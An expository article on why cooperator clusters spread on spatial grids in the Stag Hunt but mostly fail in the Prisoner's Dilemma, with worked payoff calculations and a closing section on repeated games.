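# Why cooperative clusters can win a spatial Stag Hunt when defection wins the Prisoner's Dilemma

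## The two games, the grid and the outcome without neighbours

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are two-player games that economists, biologists and philosophers use to study cooperation. In both games, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do, and two cooperators earn more than two defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player facing a cooperator earns more by defecting than by cooperating, while in the Stag Hunt she earns less.

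Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith brought into biology, replaces the two deliberating players with a large population. Each member plays one strategy, collects payoffs, and occasionally may switch strategy, usually to one with higher payoffs. In the simplest models, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In spatial models, players sit on a ring or a grid and meet only their neighbours, so cooperators can form clusters, groups of adjacent players who mostly meet each other. Under most of the usual rules for switching strategy, these clusters can take over a grid in many Stag Hunts where cooperation would die out if players met at random, but they disappear in most Prisoner's Dilemmas.

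### From a hunt to four payoffs

Jean-Jacques Rousseau told the story behind the Stag Hunt in his *Discourse on Inequality*. He supposed that early humans could cooperate only as far as their immediate interests moved them. Each man in a deer hunt understood that he had to keep his position, but if a hare ran past within reach, "undoubtedly he went after it without scruple", and he cared little that his companions lost their deer.

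In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2004) points out that the story leaves much open, such as how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer and how likely a loyal party is to succeed. He fixes these details to make it a game in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone catches nothing and gets 0.

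The same four letters name the payoffs in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators each get R, the reward, and two defectors each get P, the punishment. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), which uses these names, a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting is then better whatever the other player does, because T exceeds R against a cooperator and P exceeds S against a defector. Yet two defectors each get less than two cooperators do, because R exceeds P.

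A Stag Hunt has R > T, T at least as large as P, and P > S. Hunting stag is cooperation and hunting hare is defection, and each player does best by matching the other's choice. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone, while the Prisoner's Dilemma has only mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists think this makes the Stag Hunt the better model of cooperation, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a true Prisoner's Dilemma and so the problem of how rational players might reach it has no solution.

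One pair of games will serve for comparison.

| A player who | Symbol | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates with a cooperator | R | 2 | 3.5 |
| defects against a cooperator | T | 3 | 3 |
| defects against a defector | P | 1 | 1 |
| cooperates with a defector | S | 0 | 0 |

The two games differ only in R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Repeating this Prisoner's Dilemma with the same partner can produce this Stag Hunt, up to a constant added to every payoff, so the pairing is less arbitrary than it looks. In Rousseau's story, a hare hunter's payoff doesn't depend on what the other hunter does, but here he earns 3 beside a stag hunter and only 1 beside another hare hunter. Skyrms allows for a small gap of this kind, because a lone hare hunter has no rival for the hare, but this gap is large.

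### A population in which everyone can meet everyone

Suppose first that the players have no neighbours. A population is well-mixed when each member is equally likely to meet any other. The standard description of how strategies spread in such a population is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. Write x for the share of cooperators. The equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' average payoff − defectors' average payoff).

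The share of cooperators grows when they earn more than defectors and shrinks when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when one strategy is rare and stops it when one is absent, because a strategy spreads only through those who already play it.

A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so it earns Rx + S(1 − x) on average. A defector earns Tx + P(1 − x). With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in the table, these averages are 2x and 1 + 2x. The defector earns exactly 1 more at every value of x, so the equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x). A population that starts half cooperative has fewer than one cooperator in a hundred after five units of time. Cooperation also dies out in a population that starts 99 per cent cooperative, but it takes longer.

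In the Stag Hunt the defector still earns 1 + 2x, but the cooperator now earns 3.5x. The two are equal when 1.5x = 1, at x = 2/3. Below that share defection pays better and cooperation declines towards zero, while above it cooperation pays better and spreads to everyone. Setting the two general expressions equal gives the formula for this tipping point in any Stag Hunt:

x* = (P − S) / (R − T + P − S).

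P − S is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting, here 1. R − T is what she gains by cooperating with a cooperator instead of defecting, here 0.5. The loss is twice the gain, so cooperation breaks even when she meets two cooperators for every defector. With Skyrms's payoffs of 4, 3, 3 and 0, the loss is three times the gain and the tipping point is 75 per cent cooperators.

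Raising R from 2 to 3.5 lets cooperation take over a well-mixed population if enough of it cooperates at the start, but half is not enough. A well-mixed population that starts half cooperative ends in universal defection in both games, although cooperation initially falls a quarter as fast in the Stag Hunt as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A population that has settled on hare hunting also cannot leave that state on its own. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, observes that hare hunting has the highest payoff when nearly everyone hunts hare, so the replicator equation returns the population to that state. The same holds for any deterministic process in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

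*Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) lists four assumptions behind the equation: the population is infinite, its members meet at random or play everyone, nobody changes strategy by mutation, and a strategy's growth is proportional to its payoff advantage. A grid breaks the assumption about meetings. Some rules for changing strategy also break the one about proportional growth, and when a model drops both assumptions at once, it is hard to tell which change affected the outcome.

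### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The two equilibria of a Stag Hunt appeal to players for different reasons, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other does. In every Stag Hunt this is mutual cooperation, because R is the largest payoff. In the running example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3.5, compared with 1 for mutual defection.

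A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more on average for a player who has no idea what the other will do and treats both choices as equally likely. Cooperating then earns her (R + S)/2 and defecting earns (T + P)/2, so the strategy with the larger sum is risk-dominant. In the running game the sums are 3.5 for cooperation and 4 for defection, so defection is risk-dominant. With T, P and S unchanged, cooperation becomes risk-dominant only when R exceeds 4. At R = 4, the tipping point is one half. In every Stag Hunt, defection is risk-dominant when the tipping point is above one half, and cooperation is risk-dominant when it is below.

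Defection has the better worst case in every Stag Hunt, however large R is, because P is always more than S. That alone doesn't make it risk-dominant, which requires a higher average payoff against an opponent equally likely to cooperate or defect. Roca and colleagues' review illustrates the game with R = 6, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 1, and describes defection there as risk-dominant because it does better against a defector. By the even-odds test, however, neither strategy is risk-dominant, since R + S and T + P both equal 7 and the tipping point is one half.

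The position of the tipping point also matters when players occasionally change strategy by mistake or as an experiment. The running Stag Hunt leaves universal cooperation only if a little over a third of the population happen to become defectors at about the same time, and it leaves universal defection only if over two thirds happen to become cooperators. Skyrms argues, for his own payoffs, that a large population spends almost all its time hunting hare if such changes are rare and independent. This conclusion depends on how often people play. Roca and colleagues cite a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which each player meets a single partner before strategies change. The payoff-dominant equilibrium wins in that model, although later work found that the result depends on the population size and the mutation rate.

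### Neighbours

Skyrms doubted that random encounters in a large population were the right setting for the origin of cooperative hunting, which may have begun in small groups whose members did not meet at random. Spatial models represent non-random meeting in a simplified form by giving every player a fixed place. Each player uses the same strategy against all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs.

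The simplest arrangement is a ring, where each player has one neighbour on either side. *Best Response Games on Regular Graphs* (2013) mainly uses the ring because models on it are the easiest to work through by hand. On a square grid, there are two common choices of neighbours. Players on a four-neighbour grid meet those above, below, left and right, as in *On Evolutionary Spatial Heterogeneous Games* (2007). An eight-neighbour grid adds the four diagonal cells, so a player meets everyone a chess king could reach in one move, as the interactive simulation website EvoLudo puts it. Modellers often join opposite edges of the grid to avoid special cases at the border.

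Adding the diagonals doubles the number of partners and also makes some of a player's neighbours adjacent to each other. A player's eight neighbours form 28 pairs, of which 12 are adjacent, so the clustering coefficient (the probability that two neighbours of a player are themselves neighbours) is 3/7, or about 0.43. On the four-neighbour grid it is 0, because no two neighbours of a player are adjacent. In an eight-neighbour cluster, a cooperator's partners therefore also support one another.

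### Three ways of changing strategy

A grid determines who plays whom, but a model also needs a rule for how players revise their strategies. Three such rules are common. They can be illustrated with one step of the Stag Hunt on a ring where a long run of cooperators meets a long run of defectors. The last cooperator in the run has one cooperating and one defecting neighbour, so she earns 3.5 + 0 = 3.5. Her cooperating neighbour stands between two cooperators and earns 3.5 + 3.5 = 7. Her defecting neighbour stands between her and another defector and earns 3 + 1 = 4.

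Under the rule of copying the best neighbour, which Nowak and May used in the 1992 paper that started this line of research, a player takes the strategy of her highest-paid neighbour if that neighbour earned more than she did. Chance plays no part. The last cooperator's highest-paid neighbour is the cooperator with 7, so she goes on cooperating. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma she earns 2 and both neighbours earn 4, and the rule gives no answer until someone adds a way of breaking ties.)

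Proportional imitation makes a player slower to switch. She looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, divide the difference by the largest gap that the payoffs and the number of neighbours allow, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. On this ring the largest gap is 7. The last cooperator has a one-in-two chance of looking at the defector, who earned 0.5 more, and if she does, she copies it with probability 0.5/7, or 1/14. She therefore defects with probability 1/28. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the same calculation gives 1/6.

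A player who uses best reply ignores her neighbours' earnings and picks the strategy with the highest payoff against what they are playing now. Against one cooperator and one defector, cooperating earns 3.5 and defecting earns 4, so the last cooperator switches to defection for certain. The same player in the same position therefore stays put, wavers slightly or defects, depending on the rule.

Best reply is more demanding than copying, because a player has to know the game's payoffs and work out what she would earn. Economists use it more than physicists do. Copying can only spread strategies that somebody already plays, whereas best reply can bring back one that has died out, as Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) stress in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*. If everyone on a grid cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, copiers will cooperate for ever because they have no defector to copy,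 but a player who chooses her best reply will defect at the first opportunity. In the Stag Hunt she would go on cooperating, because against a cooperator she earns 3.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting.

In a well-mixed population, the choice of rule seldom changes the final outcome. When half the players in the Stag Hunt cooperate, for example, defectors earn 2 on average and cooperators 1.75, and all three rules lead to defection. In a large well-mixed population, proportional imitation reproduces the replicator equation up to a change in the unit of time, so if it gives a different result on a grid, the grid is the cause. If copying the best neighbour or best reply gives a different result there, the rule may be part of the cause.

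### How neighbours could make a difference

In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is better than defecting once the share of cooperators among the players one meets passes a tipping point, here two thirds. On a grid, that share varies from place to place. A player with eight neighbours does better by cooperating when at least six of them cooperate. If equal numbers of cooperators and defectors are placed at random, about one player in seven has six or more cooperating neighbours, even though the population as a whole is below the tipping point. Roca and colleagues therefore explain the growth of clusters by the local shares of cooperators around players at the clusters' edges, rather than by the share in the whole population.

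In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with n cooperators among her eight neighbours earns 2n by cooperating and 8 + 2n by defecting. Defecting always earns 8 more, so cooperation is never the best reply on any grid. Copying can still favour cooperation, because a copier compares herself with players who have different neighbours. A cooperator deep in a cluster can earn more than a defector who has few cooperators to exploit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma she needs at least five more cooperating neighbours than the defector has. In the Stag Hunt one more can be enough, since a cooperator with five cooperating neighbours earns 17.5 and a defector with four earns 16. Whether copying favours cooperators in either game depends on how many cooperating neighbours the players on each side have along the boundary between a region of cooperators and a region of defectors.

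## One block of cooperators on a grid where players copy their best-paid neighbour

In *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (1992), Martin Nowak and Robert May placed cooperators and defectors on a square grid. Each player played a Prisoner's Dilemma against its neighbours, then all players simultaneously copied the neighbour with the highest payoff. The payoffs were R = 1, S = 0, P at or very near 0, and T between 1 and 2. Defectors would have won in a well-mixed population, but on the grid cooperators survived in clusters over much of that range of T. For some values of T, the clusters kept growing, colliding and breaking up.

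Under this rule, a reader can follow a small pattern from round to round by hand. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, a chapter of *Evolutionary Dynamics*, notes that a player's next strategy depends on the 25 cells of the five-by-five square centred on her, because her neighbours' payoffs depend on their own neighbours. The patterns below all use the eight-neighbour grid, starting with the simplest boundary between the two strategies.

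### A straight front

Suppose that everyone to the left of a vertical line cooperates and everyone to the right defects. A cooperator on this front has two cooperating neighbours beside her on the line and three behind her, and she faces three defectors, so she earns 5R + 3S. The defector opposite her has three cooperating neighbours and five defecting ones and earns 3T + 5P. The best-paid cooperators he can see are the ones on the front, so he switches if they earn more than he and his fellow defectors do:

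5R + 3S > 3T + 5P, which is the same as (R − P)/(T − S) > 3/5.

The cooperator behind the front one has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8R. The front cooperator therefore switches to defection only if a defector opposite her earns more than 8R, so for a range of payoffs neither side changes strategy.

With T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a defector on the front earns 14 whatever R is. A cooperator on the front earns 5R, and one just behind it earns 8R. The front retreats if 8R is less than 14 (R below 1.75), advances if 5R is more than 14 (R above 2.8), and otherwise stays where it is. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, R = 2, so the front cooperator earns 10, the defector opposite earns 14 and the cooperator behind earns 16, and nobody changes strategy. In the Stag Hunt, R = 3.5, so the front cooperator earns 17.5 and the defectors opposite switch to cooperating.

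It may seem odd that the front advances in this Stag Hunt. The front cooperator has only five cooperating neighbours, and she needs six for cooperation to be her better choice. If she alone had defected, she would have earned 5T + 3P = 18 instead of 17.5. But the defector opposite does not have her neighbours. He has two fewer cooperators to exploit, which costs him 2(T − P) = 4. The gap between them therefore has two parts:

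front cooperator's lead = [5(R − T) − 3(P − S)] + 2(T − P).

The bracket is what she gains or loses by cooperating rather than defecting in her own place, and the last term is how much more her place is worth than his. Her lead is −0.5 + 4 = 3.5 in the Stag Hunt and −8 + 4 = −4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A copier sees only the totals, so the advantage of her place counts in favour of cooperation even though her own cooperation did not create it. Copying can therefore spread a strategy that is a mistake for each player who adopts it.

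Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, call T − R greed and P − S fear, using both words for payoff differences and not for feelings. The front advances when greed plus fear is less than two thirds of R − P, the value of cooperating together. It retreats when greed alone is more than five thirds of R − P. Fear does not appear in the second condition because the cooperator whom the front players copy has no defecting neighbours. Raising R from 2 to 3.5 helps the cooperators under both conditions, since it lowers greed from 1 to −0.5 and raises R − P from 1 to 2.5.

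Because the front stands still over a band of payoffs, some changes are also hard to undo. Kitts and colleagues fixed R − P at 8, so the front advances when greed and fear add up to less than about 5.33. In one of their simulations, with greed at 3.4 and fear at 2, cooperation survived only in small enclaves. When they lowered fear to 1.9, the total fell from 5.4 to 5.3 and cooperation spread widely. When they raised fear back to 2, the spread stopped, but the cooperators kept the ground they had gained.

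### A 3-by-3 block, round by round

A cluster has corners as well as sides, and corner players have fewer cooperating neighbours. The smallest square with a fully sheltered player inside it is three cells wide. Surrounded by defectors, it gives these payoffs:

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 2) | Stag Hunt (R = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperator at the centre | 8 | 16 | 28 |
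| cooperator in the middle of a side | 5 | 10 | 17.5 |
| cooperator at a corner | 3 | 6 | 10.5 |
| defector facing the middle of a side | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| defector facing the end of a side | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| defector diagonally off a corner | 1 | 10 | 10 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the block neither grows nor shrinks. Its eight outer members all touch the centre player, who earns 16, more than any defector, so they go on cooperating. The defectors around the block touch cooperators who earn at most 10, and each defector either earns more than 10 or has a defecting neighbour who does, so they go on defecting.

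In the Stag Hunt, the twelve defectors facing the sides of the block each have a cooperating neighbour who earns 17.5. No defector earns more than 14, so all twelve become cooperators. The four defectors diagonally off the corners keep defecting, because their only cooperating neighbour earns 10.5 and two of their defecting neighbours earn 12. The block now has 21 members and looks like a five-by-five square without its corners. Nowak finds the same shape in his own game when T lies between 3/2 and 5/3.

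In the next round the four missing corners fill in, because the defector in each corner now touches a cooperator who has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 24.5. Three more cells beyond each side also become cooperators. Eight other defectors face a tie, since the best-paid cooperator and the best-paid defector next to them both earn 14. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, lets a player keep her strategy in a tie, so the block has 37 members. Kitts and colleagues have players choose at random between tied neighbours, and some of the eight would then join. Under Hauert's rule the block reaches 61 members a round later.

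A block's survival depends on its starting size. In the Stag Hunt, four cooperators in a two-by-two square earn 10.5 each, while the defectors beside them earn 12, so the square disappears in the first round. In a two-by-three rectangle, the two middle cooperators each have five cooperating neighbours and earn 17.5, so the rectangle grows to a four-by-three block of twelve in the first round. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, both shapes disappear immediately.

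### One defector among cooperators

The reverse test starts with a grid full of cooperators and turns one of them into a defector. The defector plays eight cooperators and earns 8T = 24. Each of its neighbours plays seven cooperators and the defector, earning 7R + S, and the players beyond them earn 8R.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma those amounts are 14 and 16. All eight neighbours see the defector's 24 and copy him, forming a three-by-three square of defectors. The defector in the middle now earns 8 because he has no cooperating neighbours, but the four at the corners each touch five cooperators and earn 18. That is more than any cooperator on the grid can earn, and every cooperator bordering the square touches a corner defector, so the square grows to 25 cells. After that, the middles of its sides lag behind because a straight front does not move at R = 2, while the corners keep advancing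 one diagonal step per round.

In the Stag Hunt, the defector earns 24 and each of his neighbours earns 24.5, so he copies them and starts cooperating after one round. His neighbours keep cooperating because their own best-paid neighbours are cooperators who earn 28.

Between these two cases lie several others, and sliding R upwards with T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 passes through all of them:

| R | Game | Straight front | A lone defector among cooperators |
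|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.75 | Prisoner's Dilemma | retreats | spreads in growing squares |
| 1.75 to 2.25 | Prisoner's Dilemma | stands still | spreads from the corners |
| 2.25 to 2.57 | Prisoner's Dilemma | stands still | becomes a square of nine and stops |
| 2.57 to 2.8 | Prisoner's Dilemma | stands still | cycles through 1, 9 and 5 cells |
| 2.8 to 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma | advances | cycles through 1, 9 and 5 cells |
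| 3 to 3.43 | Stag Hunt | advances | stays where he is, alone |
| above 3.43 | Stag Hunt | advances | disappears in one round |

The change from Prisoner's Dilemma to Stag Hunt at R = 3 does not affect the front, but it does stop a lone defector from converting anybody. His payoff of 8T no longer exceeds the 8R earned by the cooperators on the other side of his neighbours, whom those neighbours can also copy.

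### What the inside of a cluster owes to R > T

A defector earns at most 8T, when all eight of its neighbours cooperate. A cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours earns 8R. In a Stag Hunt R is larger than T, so the centre of a three-by-three block of cooperators earns more than any defector on the grid. The other eight members of the block all neighbour the centre, so they never copy a defector, and the block is permanent.

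In the Prisoner's Dilemma the block also stayed unchanged, but only because the defectors around it had few cooperators to exploit. With R = 2, a defector with five or more cooperating neighbours earns more than the centre's 16. A defector facing the middle of a side has three cooperating neighbours in the block. If two stray cooperators stand on his other side for even one round, he earns 18, and the three block members who touch him defect in the next round. Hauert calls the static islands of cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma very fragile, since the slightest randomness in the rule for changing strategy eliminates them.

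Foxall and Lanchier (2016), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, proved a theorem for the Stag Hunt half of this argument. Their players sit on an infinite grid, revise their strategies at random times rather than all together, and copy their best-paid neighbour even if they earned more themselves. Each player independently starts as a cooperator with the same probability. If R is larger than both T and P, the grid settles into a pattern in which cooperators keep a positive share. With eight neighbours, cooperation takes over completely if 7R + S > 8T. A lone defector becomes a cooperator under the same condition, which the running Stag Hunt narrowly meets, with 24.5 against 24.

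The theorem holds for any starting share of cooperators above zero, whereas a well-mixed population needs more than two thirds. This is partly because the grid is infinite, so it always contains a large enough block somewhere. On a grid of 10,000 cells where half the players cooperate at random, each position has a 1 in 512 chance of holding a three-by-three block of cooperators, so about 20 exist at the start. If only one player in ten cooperates, the chance falls to one in a billion, and the grid will almost certainly contain none.

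### Growth does not follow the order of the payoffs

With R = 2.9 and T = 3 the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet the cooperators' front advances, because a cooperator on it earns 14.5 and the defector opposite earns 14. She would earn 3.5 more by defecting, but she has five cooperating neighbours and the defector opposite has three, a difference that adds 4 to a defector's payoff. A three-by-three block of cooperators grows to 21, 37 and then 61 cells, exactly as in the Stag Hunt.

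This game lacks the Stag Hunt's protection against a single defector inside the cluster. He earns 24, while the best cooperator his neighbours can see earns 23.2, so they all copy him. In the resulting square of nine, the corner defectors earn 18 and touch a cooperator who earns 20.3, so they return to cooperation. The other five see no cooperator earning more than 17.4, which is less than the corner defectors' 18, so they keep defecting and form a cross. The cross's four arms then touch cooperators who earn 20.3 and convert as well, but the defector in the middle sees only cooperators with 14.5 and the arms with 18. He keeps defecting, and the cycle restarts. Nowak describes the same cycle of 1, 9 and 5 cells in the 1992 game for T between 6/5 and 7/5. Defection never dies out in such a population, but it never covers more than nine cells at each spot, as long as the spots are far enough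 apart.

The Stag Hunt payoff order does not guarantee that the block grows either. With Skyrms's payoffs of 4, 3, 3 and 0 (R, T, P, S), a stag hunter on the front earns 5 × 4 = 20 and the hare hunter opposite earns 8 × 3 = 24. The hare hunter therefore keeps hunting hare. The stag hunter keeps hunting stag because a neighbour behind her earns 32, so the front does not move. The ratio (R − P)/(T − S) is 1/3, below the 3/5 needed for the front to advance.

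With these payoffs, a hare hunter gets 3 from every neighbour, whether that neighbour hunts stag or hare. T − P is therefore zero, and the term that moved the front forward in the other games disappears. A hare hunter switches only if he touches a stag hunter who has at least seven stag-hunting neighbours and so earns at least 28. That happens in a notch or a hole in a cluster but not along a flat side. Clusters can therefore fill their gaps, and a lone hare hunter among stag hunters converts at once, but a square block surrounded by hare hunters never changes size.

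R > T keeps defectors out of a cluster's interior, and the front inequality determines whether its sides move outwards. The familiar Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 meet neither condition, since R is below T and the front inequality's ratio, (R − P)/(T − S), is 2/5. In the running pair, raising R from 2 to 3.5 passes both the threshold for spreading, at 2.8, and the threshold for protecting the interior, at 3.

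### Corners on the four-neighbour grid

Without the diagonals the arithmetic changes. A cooperator at the corner of a block now has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours and earns 2R + 2S. The defector beside her touches one cooperator and earns T + 3P. Hauert gives the condition for the corner to grow as T < 2 + 2S, with the payoffs rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, together with S > −1. In the original payoffs the first part reads

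2R + 2S > T + 3P.

With T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this requires R > 3, which is also the boundary between the two games. A two-by-two block on the four-neighbour grid therefore grows in the running Stag Hunt, where its cooperators score 7 and the adjacent defectors score 6, and vanishes in any Prisoner's Dilemma with these values of T, P and S. The sides of larger blocks advance when 3R + S exceeds T + 3P, which here means R > 2, so for R between 2 and 3 a cluster can expand along its sides while its corners stay behind. Nowak reports that clusters growing this way in his game produce a network of horizontal and vertical lines, which he compares to a railway.

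Hauert checked such conditions against simulations on a grid of 51 by 51 players, for values of S and T from −5 to 5. When 20 per cent of players cooperated at the start, the share of cooperators changed sharply along the line that his corner condition predicts for four neighbours and the front condition predicts for eight. When 80 per cent cooperated at the start, the line was mostly hidden, because random patterns then contain many larger clusters. He concluded that the fate of a single three-by-three block is a useful rule of thumb for the whole grid. Roca and colleagues later objected that he had stopped his simulations of the rules that involve chance far too early, and they found that the gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma nearly vanishes under those rules. Their objection does not affect the hand calculations for copying the best neighbour.

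Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, also compared payoffs at the edges of small patterns, such as stripes and pairs, on the four-neighbour grid. He then changed a few players' strategies in random starting populations and measured whether the difference grew. The borders between orderly and chaotic behaviour followed the payoff values at which the two competing players at a pattern's edge earn the same. When half the players cooperated at the start, small differences also grew across much of the Stag Hunt. A single block is thus easier to predict than a population with many ragged clusters, even in a game that favours the clusters.

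### What survives when the front stops

The game that Nowak and May studied has R = 1 and P = S = 0, so the front inequality becomes T < 5/3. The corner players in a square of defectors each earn 5T and gain ground when this exceeds 8, which happens when T > 8/5. Between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators therefore gain ground along straight fronts and lose it at corners. Nowak attributes the constantly changing patterns of the 1992 model to this conflict, and he finds that about 30 per cent of players cooperate in this range from most starting patterns. Cooperators dominate below 8/5, and defectors dominate above 5/3.

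The running games have no such zone, because defectors' corners gain only when R is below 2.25 and cooperators' sides gain only when R is above 2.8. The difference comes from fear, P − S, which is zero in Nowak and May's game and 1 in the running pair. Fear slows cooperators on the front without helping defectors at their corners.

Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, returned to the 1992 game to identify and count the clusters that keep cooperation going. He used a 100 by 100 grid with joined edges, where each player had eight neighbours, and placed equal numbers of cooperators and defectors at random. For each of 24 values of T between 1 and 2, he ran the model 1,000 times for 100 rounds, and a program then sorted the remaining clusters by shape.

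| T | Average share of cooperators after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.88 |
| 1.60 | 0.43 |
| 1.65 | 0.21 |
| 1.67 | 0.0002 |
| 2.00 | 0.000008 |

When T is just above 5/3, only about two players in 10,000 still cooperate on average. Every surviving cluster is a full rectangle at least three cells wide. At T = 1.67, 77 per cent of the clusters are three by three and 19 per cent are three by four. The results are identical at T = 1.67, 1.68 and 1.70 because changing T matters only when it changes which of two payoff sums is larger.

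Segovia-Martin calculates that an isolated block grows below T = 5/3, stays the same size from 5/3 to 8/3 and decays above that. The blocks that survive at T = 1.67 would therefore be safe at any T in his simulations if nothing else were near them. He argues that the collapse depends on how often such blocks form and get the chance to grow, not on any weakness in the blocks themselves. From about T = 1.60, the irregular and merely compact clusters that supplied most of the growth at lower values stop growing or fall apart.

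This explains the first part of the fall, from 0.88 to 0.21, and agrees with Nowak's account, because defectors exploit corners in irregular borders. The last part, from 0.21 to almost nothing, happens exactly where the front inequality fails and the rectangles also stop growing. The 0.21 may be too low for the long run, because Nowak's populations in this range settle at about 0.30, and Segovia-Martin stopped after 100 rounds, when his runs still differed widely.

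He repeated the simulations on a random network in which everybody still has eight neighbours, but those neighbours are seldom adjacent to each other. Cooperation collapsed at a much lower T there, because compact blocks need neighbours who are also neighbours of one another. At T = 1.45 the average share of cooperators was 0.19, against 0.88 on the grid. The few clusters that survived at high T were mostly stars, each a cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperated.

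Few blocks last even on the grid. A random start contains about 20 three-by-three blocks, yet at T = 1.67 fewer than one run in four ended with any cooperators. Segovia-Martin attributes the losses to stray cooperators in the first few rounds, who raise the earnings of defectors next to a block. The threshold for T is again 8/5, above which a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns more than the 8 earned by the cooperator at the block's centre. In a Stag Hunt, all the blocks survive, however many strays there are, because even a defector with eight cooperating neighbours earns less than the cooperator at the centre.

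## A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that becomes a Stag Hunt

Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma between the same two players can produce the higher reward that lets a cluster of cooperators spread. Skyrms finds this idea in Hobbes and Hume. Hobbes replies to a fool who defends breaking promises that nobody will knowingly deal with a promise-breaker again. Hume does a service because he expects one in return.

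### Playing again with the same partner

Skyrms starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2. After each round, the two partners play another with probability 0.6, so a game lasts 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 rounds on average, 1.5 of them after the first. Each player follows either Always Defect or Trigger. A Trigger player cooperates until her partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

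Two Trigger players cooperate throughout and earn 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 each. Two defectors earn 2.5 × 2 = 5 each. When a Trigger player meets a defector, she earns 1 in the first round and he earns 4. Both then defect for an average of 1.5 rounds and earn 3 more each, so she ends with 4 and he with 7.

| Payoffs | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one round | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| one round, less 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
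| repeated with probability 0.6 | 7.5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| repeated, less 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The second and fourth rows are the running Prisoner's Dilemma and the running Stag Hunt. Subtracting a constant from every payoff doesn't change who earns more on a grid, because everyone has the same number of neighbours and every total falls by the same amount. It could change who earns more on a network where some players have more neighbours than others. Repetition has in effect raised R and left the other three payoffs unchanged.

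Trigger limits the damage a defector can do. A Trigger player who meets a defector loses 1 in the first round, compared with defecting from the start, and nothing afterwards. A defector who meets a Trigger player gains 1 in the first round but loses 1 in every later round, because the two no longer cooperate. With 1.5 later rounds on average, the defector earns 0.5 less than another Trigger player would have, which equals R − T in the running Stag Hunt.

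### How long the game has to last

The same calculation works for any continuation probability p. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, two Trigger players earn 2/(1 − p). Subtract p/(1 − p), which is what a pair earns by defecting in every round after the first, and the payoffs S, T and P return to 0, 3 and 1 for every p. The effective reward is

R = (2 − p)/(1 − p) = 1 + 1/(1 − p),

or one more than the average number of rounds. The tipping point in a well-mixed population becomes (1 − p)/p. Each threshold for R can now be read as a threshold for p.

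| p | Average rounds | Effective R | Tipping point | What happens above this p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | none | a straight front of cooperators advances |
| 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | the game is a Stag Hunt |
| 2/3 | 3 | 4 | 1/2 | cooperation is risk-dominant |

The first threshold assumes an eight-neighbour grid where players copy their best neighbour and finish a separate repeated game with every neighbour before anyone changes strategy. Trigger players then gain ground along a front once games last a little under two rounds on average. In a well-mixed population that starts half cooperative, they spread only if games average more than three rounds.

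Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, give the middle threshold for any Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a population of cooperators can resist defectors when p exceeds (T − R)/(T − P). Their cooperators play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the partner's last move. Against cooperators and defectors, it earns the same as Trigger. For the usual payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is again 1/2. The effective reward with these payoffs is 1 + 2/(1 − p), so the front already advances when p exceeds 1/3.

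### Other strategies and unrecognised partners

Skyrms's matrix has only two strategies, and adding cooperators who never retaliate can let defectors invade. As long as nobody defects, these unconditional cooperators earn the same as Trigger players, so nothing stops them from becoming common. At p = 0.6 in the running game, two cooperators of either kind earn 5 each. A defector earns 4.5 from a Trigger player but 7.5 from an unconditional cooperator. A rare defector therefore does better than the cooperators around him once more than one in six of them is unconditional.

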